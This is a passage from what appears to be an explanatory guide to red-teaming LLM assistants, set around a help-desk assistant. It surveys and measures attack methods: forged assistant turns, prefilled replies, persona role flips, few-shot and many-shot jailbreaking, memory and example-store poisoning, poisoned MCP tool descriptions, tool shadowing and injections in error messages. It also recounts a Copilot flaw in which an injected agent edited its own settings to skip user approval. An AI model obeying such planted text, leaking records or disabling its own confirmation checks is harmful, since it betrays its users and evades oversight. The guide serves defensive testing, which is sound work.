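An attacker can imitate a whole exchange by inventing turns. One template that Damianakis and Psounis quote makes it look as if the assistant has already finished the user's task, so that the attacker's request seems to be the next item. An attacker who controls the message history can insert turns with genuine assistant labels.

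The assistant's earlier turns have little or no formal authority. Damianakis and Psounis place them near the bottom of their ranking of channels, although vendors differ. These turns still influence the model, because a model tends to continue a conversation as it has gone so far. If the history contains a turn in which the assistant agreed to drop a rule, the model stays consistent by dropping it. Style may also help a forged assistant turn in a ticket pass as genuine. When Ye and colleagues relabelled assistant replies as tool output, the four models' hidden states still represented them as the assistant's, with probabilities of 85% to 98%.

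Google's result with fabricated turns is a good reason to test them separately from other injections. Long runs of invented dialogue can also be few-shot contamination, because the model can copy them as examples.

### Prefilled answers

Some model interfaces offer a feature called prefill, which lets a developer write the first words of the assistant's reply for the model to continue. Prefill has ordinary uses, such as starting the reply with an opening bracket so that the model produces structured data without an introduction.

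An attacker can use prefill to start the model's reply with words of agreement. A refusal normally comes at the beginning of an answer, and earlier research found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Once those tokens express agreement, the most natural continuation is often the content the model would otherwise have refused.

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) measured how much the choice of opening matters. They tried three simple openings on three small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard set and another model as judge. A request counted as a success if any of the three openings worked. The success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests.

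The best opening differed between models. On Qwen3-8B, the usual opening alone succeeded 61% of the time, so testing only that one would have missed much of the weakness. Qwen3-8B was also the model least likely to comply without an attack, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of resistance to prefill. Gemma-7B often started to comply and then reversed itself mid-answer, which some recent defences train models to do.

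Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also used numerical optimisation to search for stronger openings, and they call this combined attack sockpuppetting. On Llama-3.1-8B it beat their version of an established optimised attack, which places its text in the user's message, by up to 64 percentage points. Part of that advantage came from a change in the target phrase, and the difference nearly disappeared on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when both attacks used the same phrase. They advise defenders to worry more about the simple openings, which take almost no effort to produce and did at least as well as the combined attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

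Kien Do, a developer at the security firm Trend Micro, tested prefill on 11 models of various sizes from four providers and published results for ten of them. Do calls any prefill attack "sockpuppeting", as did an earlier version of Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's paper. Each model received 420 attempts to obtain malicious code or the system prompt. On the seven models that accepted the prefill, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%. On the other three, the interface rejected the request and no attempt succeeded.

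These rates are much lower than those of Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, but the two tests are hard to compare. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis counted a request as one success if any of three attempts worked, while Do counted every attempt separately. The models and goals differed too. Because Do gives no success rate for the same requests without prefill, the figures don't isolate the effect of prefill. Trend Micro sells the scanner that ran the test, and most of the models are now several generations old.

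In one of Do's examples, the model revealed its system prompt and also listed internal settings that did not exist. A tester who tries to extract a prompt should therefore compare the output with the real prompt before reporting a leak.

### Rejecting prefilled turns at the interface

The simplest remedy is to check the order of messages before they reach the model and return an error if the last one has the assistant role. According to Do, OpenAI's interface and Amazon's Bedrock service reject such requests, and Anthropic removed prefill with its Claude 4.6 models. On Google's Vertex AI service, the policy varies by model. Popular programs for running open-weight models, including Ollama and vLLM, accept prefill by default, which leaves the check to whoever runs the server.

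Both tests included Llama-3.1-8B, and the results depended heavily on the interface. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the model directly and succeeded on 90% of requests. Bedrock, which hosted the same model, rejected all of Do's 420 attempts. A company that moves its help desk from a hosted model to its own server could lose this protection even if it keeps the same model.

According to Do, the check does not affect normal usage, but it does affect developers who use prefill to control the format of answers. Anthropic offers them alternatives, such as a setting that forces structured output.

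The check also covers only the last message, so an attacker can still put an invented assistant turn earlier in the history and end with a user message. Do's most effective attacks combined an invented agreement from the assistant with a persona and a prefilled opening, and the check would remove only the opening. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis recommend that providers of closed models sanitise or block all user input to assistant messages. At the help desk, the application could keep the conversation history on its own server and accept only the employee's newest message from the browser. A tester can verify this by submitting a request with an invented assistant turn that contains a marker word. The server should reject the request or drop the turn.

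Interface checks don't help when attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, so resistance has to come from the model's training. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list several training methods that reportedly reduce vulnerability to simple prefill, but know of no tests of those methods against their optimised version of the attack.

### Personas and the assistant axis

In a persona attack, the user changes the model's role by asking it to answer a forbidden question as a character who would do so willingly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,100 combinations of persona and question on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone.

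To find how a model's hidden states reflect its normal character, Lu and colleagues had each model they studied play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the hidden states of its answers for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction they call the assistant axis. The further an answer's hidden states lie towards the assistant end of this axis, the closer the model is to its default character.

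Their defence, activation capping, sets a minimum position on this axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the minimum position. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise h stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

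The cut is substantial, but a model that gave harmful answers 65% of the time would still give them about 26% of the time. Lu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best setting from the same measurements they report, so the effect on new personas could be smaller. None of the three models is a frontier model or used extended reasoning. The method requires access to hidden states, so a company that rents its model from another company could not apply it.

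Lu and colleagues also found that models can leave their default character without an attack. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Distance from the default made harmful answers more likely but did not determine them. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Red teams should therefore include some long conversations, since single-message tests cannot detect gradual drift.

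The assistant axis is a partial defense against role flip because it addresses the model's confusion about its own role. It could also help against prefills and invented turns that draw the model into another character, although Lu and colleagues did not test it on them. It offers much less against a ticket that imitates an employee, because that attack works on a model in its default character. The help-desk assistant could stay where its developers want it on the axis and still send the record, since helping the person it takes for the employee is its normal job.

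## How do planted examples steer a model (few-shot contamination)?

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its context. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate it, even without being asked to. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context. Each example is called a "shot", so a prompt with a handful of them is a few-shot prompt.

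In few-shot contamination, an attacker plants or alters examples so that the model learns the wrong task from them. The examples can be invented conversation turns, but they don't have to imitate a speaker. A wrong label in a list of worked examples may be enough.

Benchmark contamination is a different problem with a similar name. Test questions leak into a model's training data, usually by accident, and training on them changes the model's weights. The model's test score then partly reflects memory, which misleads anyone who relies on the score.

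### Where an attacker can corrupt examples

| Place | Who can write to it | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | The user, or the author of text that the user pastes | Mostly that user's session |
| A developer's store of worked examples | The developer's staff, and customers if their past cases become examples | Everyone whose request draws on the store |
| An agent's memory of past cases | Anyone whose requests the agent records | Later users, perhaps weeks afterwards |

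An application with a large store normally picks the few examples that most resemble the new request. An attacker who wants to change how the help desk handles printer tickets therefore only has to corrupt examples about printers. (The search that picks them works much like the document search that retrieval taint exploits.)

### A ticket classifier with wrong examples

Suppose the help desk uses a model to sort tickets into two queues, "hardware" and "access". The prompt contains a few old tickets with their labels, followed by a new ticket about a laptop screen that stays black. With correct examples, the model should answer "hardware". A tester then swaps the labels on the old tickets, so broken keyboards appear under "access" and forgotten passwords under "hardware".

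Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that can describe this case. They treat the model as if it were weighing several possible tasks and updating their probabilities after each example. With two candidate tasks, the probability that the model continues the planted pattern after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)ᴷⁿ⁺¹ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ᴷⁿ⁺¹] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)ᴷⁿ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ᴷⁿ]

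Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the starting probabilities of the planted task (swapped labels) and the normal task. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a swapped label under each task, and K measures how much the model learns from one example.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the swapped task starts with a probability of 1%, each task gives its own label a probability of 90%, and K is 1. Each swapped example multiplies the odds of the swapped task by nine, and each correct example divides them by nine.

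| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the swapped task | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| 1 swapped | 8% | 17% |
| 2 swapped | 45% | 46% |
| 3 swapped | 88% | 80% |
| 3 swapped, 1 correct | 45% | 46% |

The answer here changes abruptly, so a test with a single bad example could miss the weakness. Correct examples also offset bad ones, so an attacker who controls only part of a store may need the search to return mostly poisoned entries.

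In real models, the order of the examples, the names of the labels and the layout also affect the answer, and models differ in how easily examples can override a label's usual meaning. A help-desk team should therefore measure the tipping point on its own classifier by adding swapped examples one at a time and repeating each test with the examples in several orders.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

The same kind of learning can weaken safety training. In 2023, Wei and colleagues studied what they called an In-Context Attack, a short prompt that shows an assistant complying with a few harmful requests before presenting the attacker's real one. The attack could work even when the examples did not match the final request.

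Over the same year, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which left room for hundreds of examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested how attackers could use that room. They had a model without harmlessness training write questions and compliant answers, then shuffled the pairs and formatted them as a dialogue. They added the target question at the end and sent the whole dialogue to the target model as one query. The standard attack needed API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented conversation history.

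The table shows the share of responses from Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, that were harmful in two of the four categories of harmful request.

| Examples | Deception | Violent or hateful content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 3.9% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 28.9% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 39.1% |

A red team that stopped at eight examples would have called the model safe on harder goals. Easier goals needed fewer examples, and about eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time.

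The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request. When the target was deception, examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, while examples from discrimination alone failed. Variety therefore mattered more than matching the topic, and an attacker can use the method without already having an answer of the kind they want.

### The power law

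Anil and colleagues described the effect of adding examples with a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. C sets the starting height of the curve, α sets how fast the model learns from further examples, and K is the level the curve approaches but never passes. (This K is unrelated to the K in Arora and colleagues' formula.) When K is zero, the relationship is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales.

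If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (invented values, with natural logarithms), one example gives a value of 8, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Sixteen examples give a value of 8/√16 = 2, which raises the probability to 14%. With 64 examples the value is 1 and the probability 37%, and with 256 they are 0.5 and 61%.

Defenders care about the three terms separately because each affects the attack differently. With the same numbers, doubling C to 16 means the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%, which delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises the requirement to 4,096. If K were 2, no number of examples could push the typical probability above 14%.

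These probabilities measure how likely the model is to give one particular answer, so they differ from attack success rates. A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model is certain to comply in some form. The probabilities are useful because they reveal a trend while the success rate is still zero.

Anil and colleagues offer a possible reason for the shape. In their toy model, one component averages a signal from every example:

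hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where vᵢ is the signal from example i. The variance of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it follows that the expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap also proportional to 1/n. That is a power law with an exponent of −1. They did not test whether real models work this way.

### Does the law hold on later models?

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 examples. Their replication isn't fully independent, because Panickssery also worked on the original study.

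*PANDAS* (2025), which presents a stronger version of the attack, however, reports no consistent gain from adding examples on open models with about 8 billion parameters. It suggests that small models may lose track of long inputs, or that developers may have trained them to resist attacks of a particular length. Success rates on Llama-3.1-8B still passed 60% with 64 examples.

More examples tend to make the planted behaviour more likely, but the exact formula for this relationship is also uncertain. Arora and colleagues fitted four curves, including the power law and their own, to data from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most differences in fit were not statistically significant, so the results do not establish the power law as the best fit.

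None of these studies fitted the law to a current frontier model. In the original study, larger models learned faster from examples, which would suggest that today's models are more vulnerable if training had not changed since. But developers have had two years to train against the attack, so the old curves are not a safe basis for predictions. A red team has to measure its own target at several prompt lengths.

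### What does the model pick up from the examples?

The model might infer a task from the examples, copy their format, or stay consistent with what it seems to have done before. These explanations suggest different defences. For instance, removing dialogue labels should stop an attack that depends on format, but not one that depends on the inferred task.

Copying the format of the planted examples explains little of their effect on the model. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The height of the curve changed but its slope hardly did, and the altered versions seemed to work slightly better. In another test, they used unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange" as labels. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representation of the new labels came to resemble that of the real ones.

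*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on recent models. It studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead a model to give bad answers to unrelated questions. Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. Half the prompts presented the advice as an assistant's answers for the model to continue, and half presented the same text as documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 unrelated questions, and repeated the test with ten separate sets of advice for each topic.

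On Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the examples produced misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often than the documents, which produced them less than 1% of the time, so exposure to harmful text was not enough to cause misalignment. A question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt described the pairs as negative examples or as other people's cases.

Consistency with earlier compliance also explained little. When the prompt contained a log of the assistant's bad answers but no request to continue, the model gave misaligned answers 3.9% of the time. Asking it to continue in the same way raised the rate to 52.3%, and raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. Harmful content was still necessary, because a request to continue did not produce the effect with sound advice.

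These results favour task inference, meaning that the model treats the examples as a pattern it is supposed to follow. An explicit request to continue is also an instruction, so the largest increases may partly come from the model obeying that request. But the original comparison contained no such request and still produced a gap of 30 points.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the 2024 work for general readers, adds that harmless tasks follow curves similar to the attack's. If both use the same mechanism, a defence that weakens it could also damage a feature developers rely on.

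The effect varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 followed planted assistant turns but largely resisted the same text in tool results, while Gemini followed both. Several other frontier and open-weight models showed no difference between examples and documents. Liu and colleagues measured answers to unrelated questions, so their results do not show how often these models would comply with a harmful request after hundreds of examples.

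### Poisoned stores and memories

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker must be able to write a very long prompt. An attacker who can corrupt an application's store or memory needs far less text, because the application selects the poisoned examples and places them in another user's context.

AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write a few records into an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker uses numerical optimisation to find a short trigger phrase that causes requests containing it to retrieve the poisoned records. Other requests retrieve normal records. A poisoned agent can pass ordinary tests because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

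MINJA, published in 2025, does not require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker talks to the agent like any other user, but words the requests so that the agent produces and saves a misleading record. When someone later asks a related question, the agent retrieves that record as an example of how to respond.

Both attacks benefit from the framing that Liu and colleagues identified. An application usually presents past cases as examples to follow and a retrieved manual page as information, so the same poisoned text may have more influence in a memory than in a document index.

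A harmless test at the help desk needs two accounts. With the first, the tester asks about a printer and tries to get the assistant to save a case whose answer ends with the marker word. With the second, the tester asks an ordinary question about printers. If the marker word appears in the reply, one user's saved cases can change another user's answers.

### Limits on user-supplied dialogue

An application can reject fabricated conversation history and strip role labels from the user's text. The attacker then has to write the dialogue with made-up labels, and studies disagree about how much this affects the attack. Changing the labels did not protect the models that Anil and colleagues tested.

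Ackerman and Panickssery found a larger benefit. On one set of harmful questions, with 48 examples, replacing real labels with made-up ones raised the share of Llama's answers that two judge models rated appropriate from about 55% to 99%. In a test that tried to make the model insult the user, the same change raised the share from about 4% to between 27% and 46%, depending on the judge. They suspect that this small model sometimes failed to understand the made-up labels, so a more capable model could lose part of the protection.

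A cap on prompt length would limit the number of examples directly, but it would also stop employees from submitting long documents. It would not help if three bad examples in a store are enough to steer the model.

### Training against the attack

In the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues, ordinary safety training raised the starting height of the curve but did not change its slope. They then trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless answers, and got the same result. The models resisted short attacks better, but each further example still helped the attacker.

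Arora and colleagues' formula gives one explanation. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but not the model's ability to learn it from examples. In the ticket classifier, if the odds of the swapped task were cut ninefold, the attacker would need one extra example. They do not claim that models calculate this way, since other formulas fit equally well.

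Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope by fine-tuning Llama on about 4,000 training examples, which included attacks with real and made-up labels, ordinary conversations and a harmless pattern-completion task. Afterwards, the judges rated 96% to 100% of its answers to the longest attacks as appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the attacks with made-up labels for the difference from the earlier result. Another reason could be that their training attacks were much longer, with 8 to 65 planted examples each.

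The tests did not go beyond the lengths used in training, because the model's context window held only 8,192 tokens. On one dataset the slope became shallower but did not disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples. Modern context windows can hold many more examples than that.

The measured costs were small:

- The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before.
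- It learned a new task from examples equally well.
- Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is within the margin of error.
- Judges comparing ordinary replies side by side preferred the original model, by 53% to 22% in one set of comparisons and 53% to 18% in another.

Ackerman and Panickssery expect more varied training conversations to reduce the loss in style, but they did not test this.

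### Warnings in the prompt

Developers who cannot retrain a model can add text around the user's input. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this defence against attacks with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the input lowered the success rate only to 54%, while putting a written warning before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warning makes the model refuse legitimate requests. An attacker who knows about the warning could also write examples in which the assistant ignores such warnings.

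Liu and colleagues tested a related defence, a system message that marks the planted block as untrusted evidence. An independent rater found no misaligned answers in a sample of outputs produced with this message. The team did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

### Provenance checks on example stores

For stores and memories, the most direct defence is to control what gets in. The application can record who wrote each example and when, admit new ones only after staff have checked the label, and keep each user's remembered cases out of other users' prompts. At the help desk, a customer's ticket would then never become a worked example automatically.

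These checks take staff time, and separate memories keep the assistant from using one employee's solution to solve another's problem. None of the studies above measured those costs or the share of poisoned examples that such checks catch. Provenance shows only where an example came from. A trusted employee can mislabel a ticket by mistake, and a MINJA record lists the agent itself as its author. A red team should therefore plant some bad examples under trusted names and count how many pass the review.

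## How is an agent led to misuse its tools (tool path abuse)?

In tool path abuse, an attacker misuses an agent's legitimate tools. A tool path is the sequence of steps an agent follows to use a tool. The model reads the tool's description, chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, which are inputs such as a ticket number or an e-mail address. The application executes the call and returns the result, and the model decides on its next call. When the help-desk assistant mailed a record to the tester, the attacking text came from a ticket, but an attacker can also interfere at other points in this sequence.

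| Step | Normal use at the help desk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The application puts each tool's name, purpose and inputs in the context. | The supplier of an add-on tool hides an instruction in its description. |
| Choice | The model picks the ticket tool to look up a ticket. | The model picks a similar tool that an attacker supplied. |
| Arguments | The model fills in the recipient of an e-mail. | An attacker's text changes the recipient. |
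| Execution | The application runs the call with the assistant's permissions. | The call gives someone data that they have no right to see. |
| Returned result | The tool's output enters the context. | A ticket or an error message contains an instruction. |
| Next call | The model uses another tool if the task needs one. | The model mails out a record that it had good reason to read. |

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted 2,521 attacks from 932 papers by target. The share of attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% in the second half of 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026.

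### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The help-desk assistant is in a similar position. A stranger cannot read tickets or send mail from the company's account, but the assistant can do both, and the stranger can reach it by opening a ticket. When the assistant mails out the record, the ticket system and the mail server each receive a valid request from an authorised program, so their access checks pass.

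Employees can exploit the assistant too. If it can open every ticket but employees are allowed to see only their own, an employee can ask it for a colleague's. The application can prevent this by running each call with the permissions of the employee who is asking. This does not stop the attack through the stranger's ticket, because the employee who asked for the summary is allowed to read the record and send mail.

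### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content.
- The agent can communicate outward.

The help desk meets all three, and a single tool can too. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for agents, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

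Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft. Willison observes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is difficult because any web request, or an image or link in the displayed answer, can carry data out.

A help desk may need all three capabilities, but rarely in the same session, so the application could withdraw the e-mail tool once the context contains text from outside. The three conditions cover only theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still close or alter tickets on an attacker's behalf.

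### Poisoned tool descriptions

Willison was especially concerned about users who combine tools from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, makes this easy. When an application connects to MCP servers, each server returns the names and plain-language descriptions of its tools, and the application places them in the model's context. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the typical attack as one in which the application stores these descriptions, without validating them, before the user has asked for anything.

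Suppose the help desk adds a calendar tool from an outside supplier. The tool's description explains how to look up a date, but it also includes a rule for how the assistant should handle tickets. The model reads that rule during every request, even those unrelated to dates. The security firm Invariant Labs named this tool poisoning. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the firm's account also covers "rug pulls", in which a server changes a description after the user has approved the tool. The application should therefore require approval again whenever a description changes.

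In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions on 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. Each of their 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary request with one poisoned tool. An attack counts as successful only if the model misuses a legitimate tool on the server. The poisoned tool never runs, so the log contains only calls to trusted tools.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their better instruction following. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so this pattern may not hold for current ones.

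Attack texts that work in tool results may fail in tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues moved texts from existing injection benchmarks into tool descriptions, almost none succeeded. A bare command in a description doesn't establish when the model should act on it, whereas the texts Wang and colleagues wrote specified when the action applied and gave a plausible reason for it. A red team that only copies its ticket injections into descriptions could therefore wrongly conclude that the descriptions are safe.

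*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) has more recent results, from tests in which the tools really ran. It combined 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 combinations. The reported success rate is 22.9%, or 2,113 vulnerable combinations. (That number is 21.7% of 9,720, so the rate presumably excludes some runs.)

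The study graded the evidence for each success. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence showed only that the agent issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0%, the attacker's server also recorded contact, and in the remaining 12.1%, it received a planted secret. Verified theft therefore occurred in fewer than 3% of all combinations. Comparing success rates across studies requires knowing which of these outcomes each study counted.

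*Weighing the Envelope* summarises research in which attack success depended heavily on the choice of model but little on the choice of framework. A review of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the 12 frameworks. If none has one, small differences between them are unsurprising and do not show that protections around a model are useless.

### Manipulated choices and altered arguments

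An attacker who supplies a tool may want the model to choose it, because the model then sends the attacker the tool's arguments, including any private data in them. *Weighing the Envelope* describes ToolHijacker, an attack that uses numerical optimisation to write the tool's documentation.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied web pages that register tools with a visiting agent. Two of its attacks relied mainly on the presence of a malicious tool. They worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged 94% and 100% success across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five other attacks relied on how the page described the tool, and their average success rate fell only from about 39% on the older models to 30% on the newer ones. A better model may resist misleading descriptions more often, but upgrading the model does little if any page can add a tool, so the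 application has to control whose tools it accepts.

The model can also choose the right tool but fill in the wrong arguments. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes an attack called tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another. At the help desk, an employee asks the assistant to e-mail a summary to a colleague. The assistant calls the e-mail tool but enters a different address because of a rule in the calendar tool's description, even though the calendar tool never runs.

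In those tests, applications ran the altered call without further checks. Some displayed a warning that the request appeared to violate the usage policy but still ran the tool. This is another reason for testers to check the test mailbox as well as the displayed answer.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* gives tool shadowing a medium risk score of 21, compared with 37 for instructions spread through a tool's whole definition. Shadowing scores lower partly because it gets zero points for ease of discovery. That is not a good reason for a red team to give it low priority, since defenders are also likely to miss an attack that is hard to discover.

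*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow attacks, which need an extra tool call, from data-flow attacks, which only change the arguments of a call the user wanted. Taking tools away from the agent can stop a control-flow attack, but not a data-flow attack, because the user's own task needs the same tools.

### Chains of ordinary calls

Some tool calls that are harmless on their own cause harm when made in sequence. The help-desk assistant routinely reads tickets and sends e-mails, but it would be stealing data if it read a private ticket and then e-mailed it to a stranger.

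In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built one of the first benchmarks to include such chains of tool calls. They wrote 17 user requests that lead the agent to fetch outside content, such as product reviews or shared notes. They paired each request with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm with one call, such as booking a medical appointment without the user's consent. The other 32 require the agent to retrieve private data and then e-mail it to the attacker.

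Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft the cases and corrected them by hand. About 30% of the drafted instructions lacked details that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale. An agent would have stopped to ask for the missing detail, and the test would have counted this as resistance.

GPT-4, prompted to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of valid responses. In the theft cases, it retrieved the private data 32.7% of the time and forwarded the data in 97.7% of those retrievals. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI fine-tuned for tool use retrieved the data in only 10.1% of cases, but always forwarded it when it did. Checking each call separately would allow both steps. A rule about the sequence of calls could catch the theft, for example by blocking mail to outside addresses after the agent has read a private record.

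In InjecAgent, adding a fixed phrase that demanded obedience raised the attack success rate to 47% for GPT-4 but lowered it from 11.4% to 3.4% for Claude 2. Comparing models on a single wording can therefore be misleading. InjecAgent remains useful mainly for its design, because the models it tested are now several generations old and each test starts after the agent has fetched the attacker's text.

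### Instructions in error messages

When a tool fails, an agent normally reads the error message and tries to correct the problem. Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, suspected that this makes agents more willing to follow instructions in error messages than in ordinary results. MCP passes both to the model as text, without assigning them different levels of trust.

Patel and Pai's test agent had five tools, including a code search tool and an e-mail tool. The attacker controlled the search tool and tried to make the agent e-mail workspace data to a test address. The researchers put the same instructions into three successful search results and one error message, and tested four models.

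| Model | Success with ordinary results | Success with the original error message | Success across all error variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% |

On average, the instructions succeeded 16.7% of the time when placed in ordinary results and 50% when placed in the error message, which Patel and Pai describe as a tripling. The sample is very small. If each text ran once per model, these figures are two successes in twelve tests and two in four, a difference that chance could easily produce. With Qwen3-Coder, the instructions succeeded more often in ordinary results than in the error message.

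Patel and Pai then changed one property of the error at a time, such as its type, tone or urgency. After one round, they had at least one variant that worked against each of the four models. Placing the instruction between the explanation of the error and some harmless text was the only change that worked on all four. They did not vary successful tool results in the same way, so the experiment shows that errors can carry effective injections and that their layout matters, but not that errors are generally more dangerous than results.

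GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in 44% of the responses in which it took the attacker's action, so a warning in the answer does not prove that the agent stopped.

The same texts failed completely against Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, two coding products built on models from the test. Patel and Pai credit the products' instruction files and approval checks. Both products also had another way to search the code, so an error from the attacker's tool did not block the task. The help desk has no substitute for its ticket tool, so a team there should run its own comparison. It could put a marker-word instruction into equal numbers of ticket results and error messages, varying the layout of both. If the model follows the instruction more often when it appears in error messages, the application can pass the model a fixed error code instead of the tool's free text.

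### The GitHub Copilot flaw

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how an agent can remove the checks on its own actions. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a blog post by one of the researchers who discovered the flaw, reports that Copilot's agent could write files in a project folder without asking the user. The same folder held a settings file with an option to turn off user confirmation for later actions.

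An attacker could plant an instruction in source code, on a web page or in a tool result. If Copilot followed it, the agent changed a setting in a project file and could then run commands on the developer's computer without approval. The change needed no special permission because editing project files is ordinary work for a coding agent.

The blog's author reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, fixed it in its August updates. The official record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 and rates it 7.8 out of 10 (high severity). It lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product, while the blog's author demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a related editor. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

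Embrace The Red points out that other configuration files, including those of a second agent in the same folder, posed similar risks. A red team should list every file and setting that controls an agent's permissions and check whether the agent can write to any of them.

### Least privilege and user confirmation

Some defences restrict what an agent can do even when an attacker has misled the model. The simplest is least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that answers questions from manuals needs no e-mail tool, and one that e-mails employees needs no permission to e-mail anyone else. The tool or the server should enforce these limits, because a limit written only in the system prompt fails if the model doesn't follow it.

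Least privilege works poorly when the task is broad. An assistant that answers customers must be able to send messages to outside addresses, and an attacker can use the same permission.

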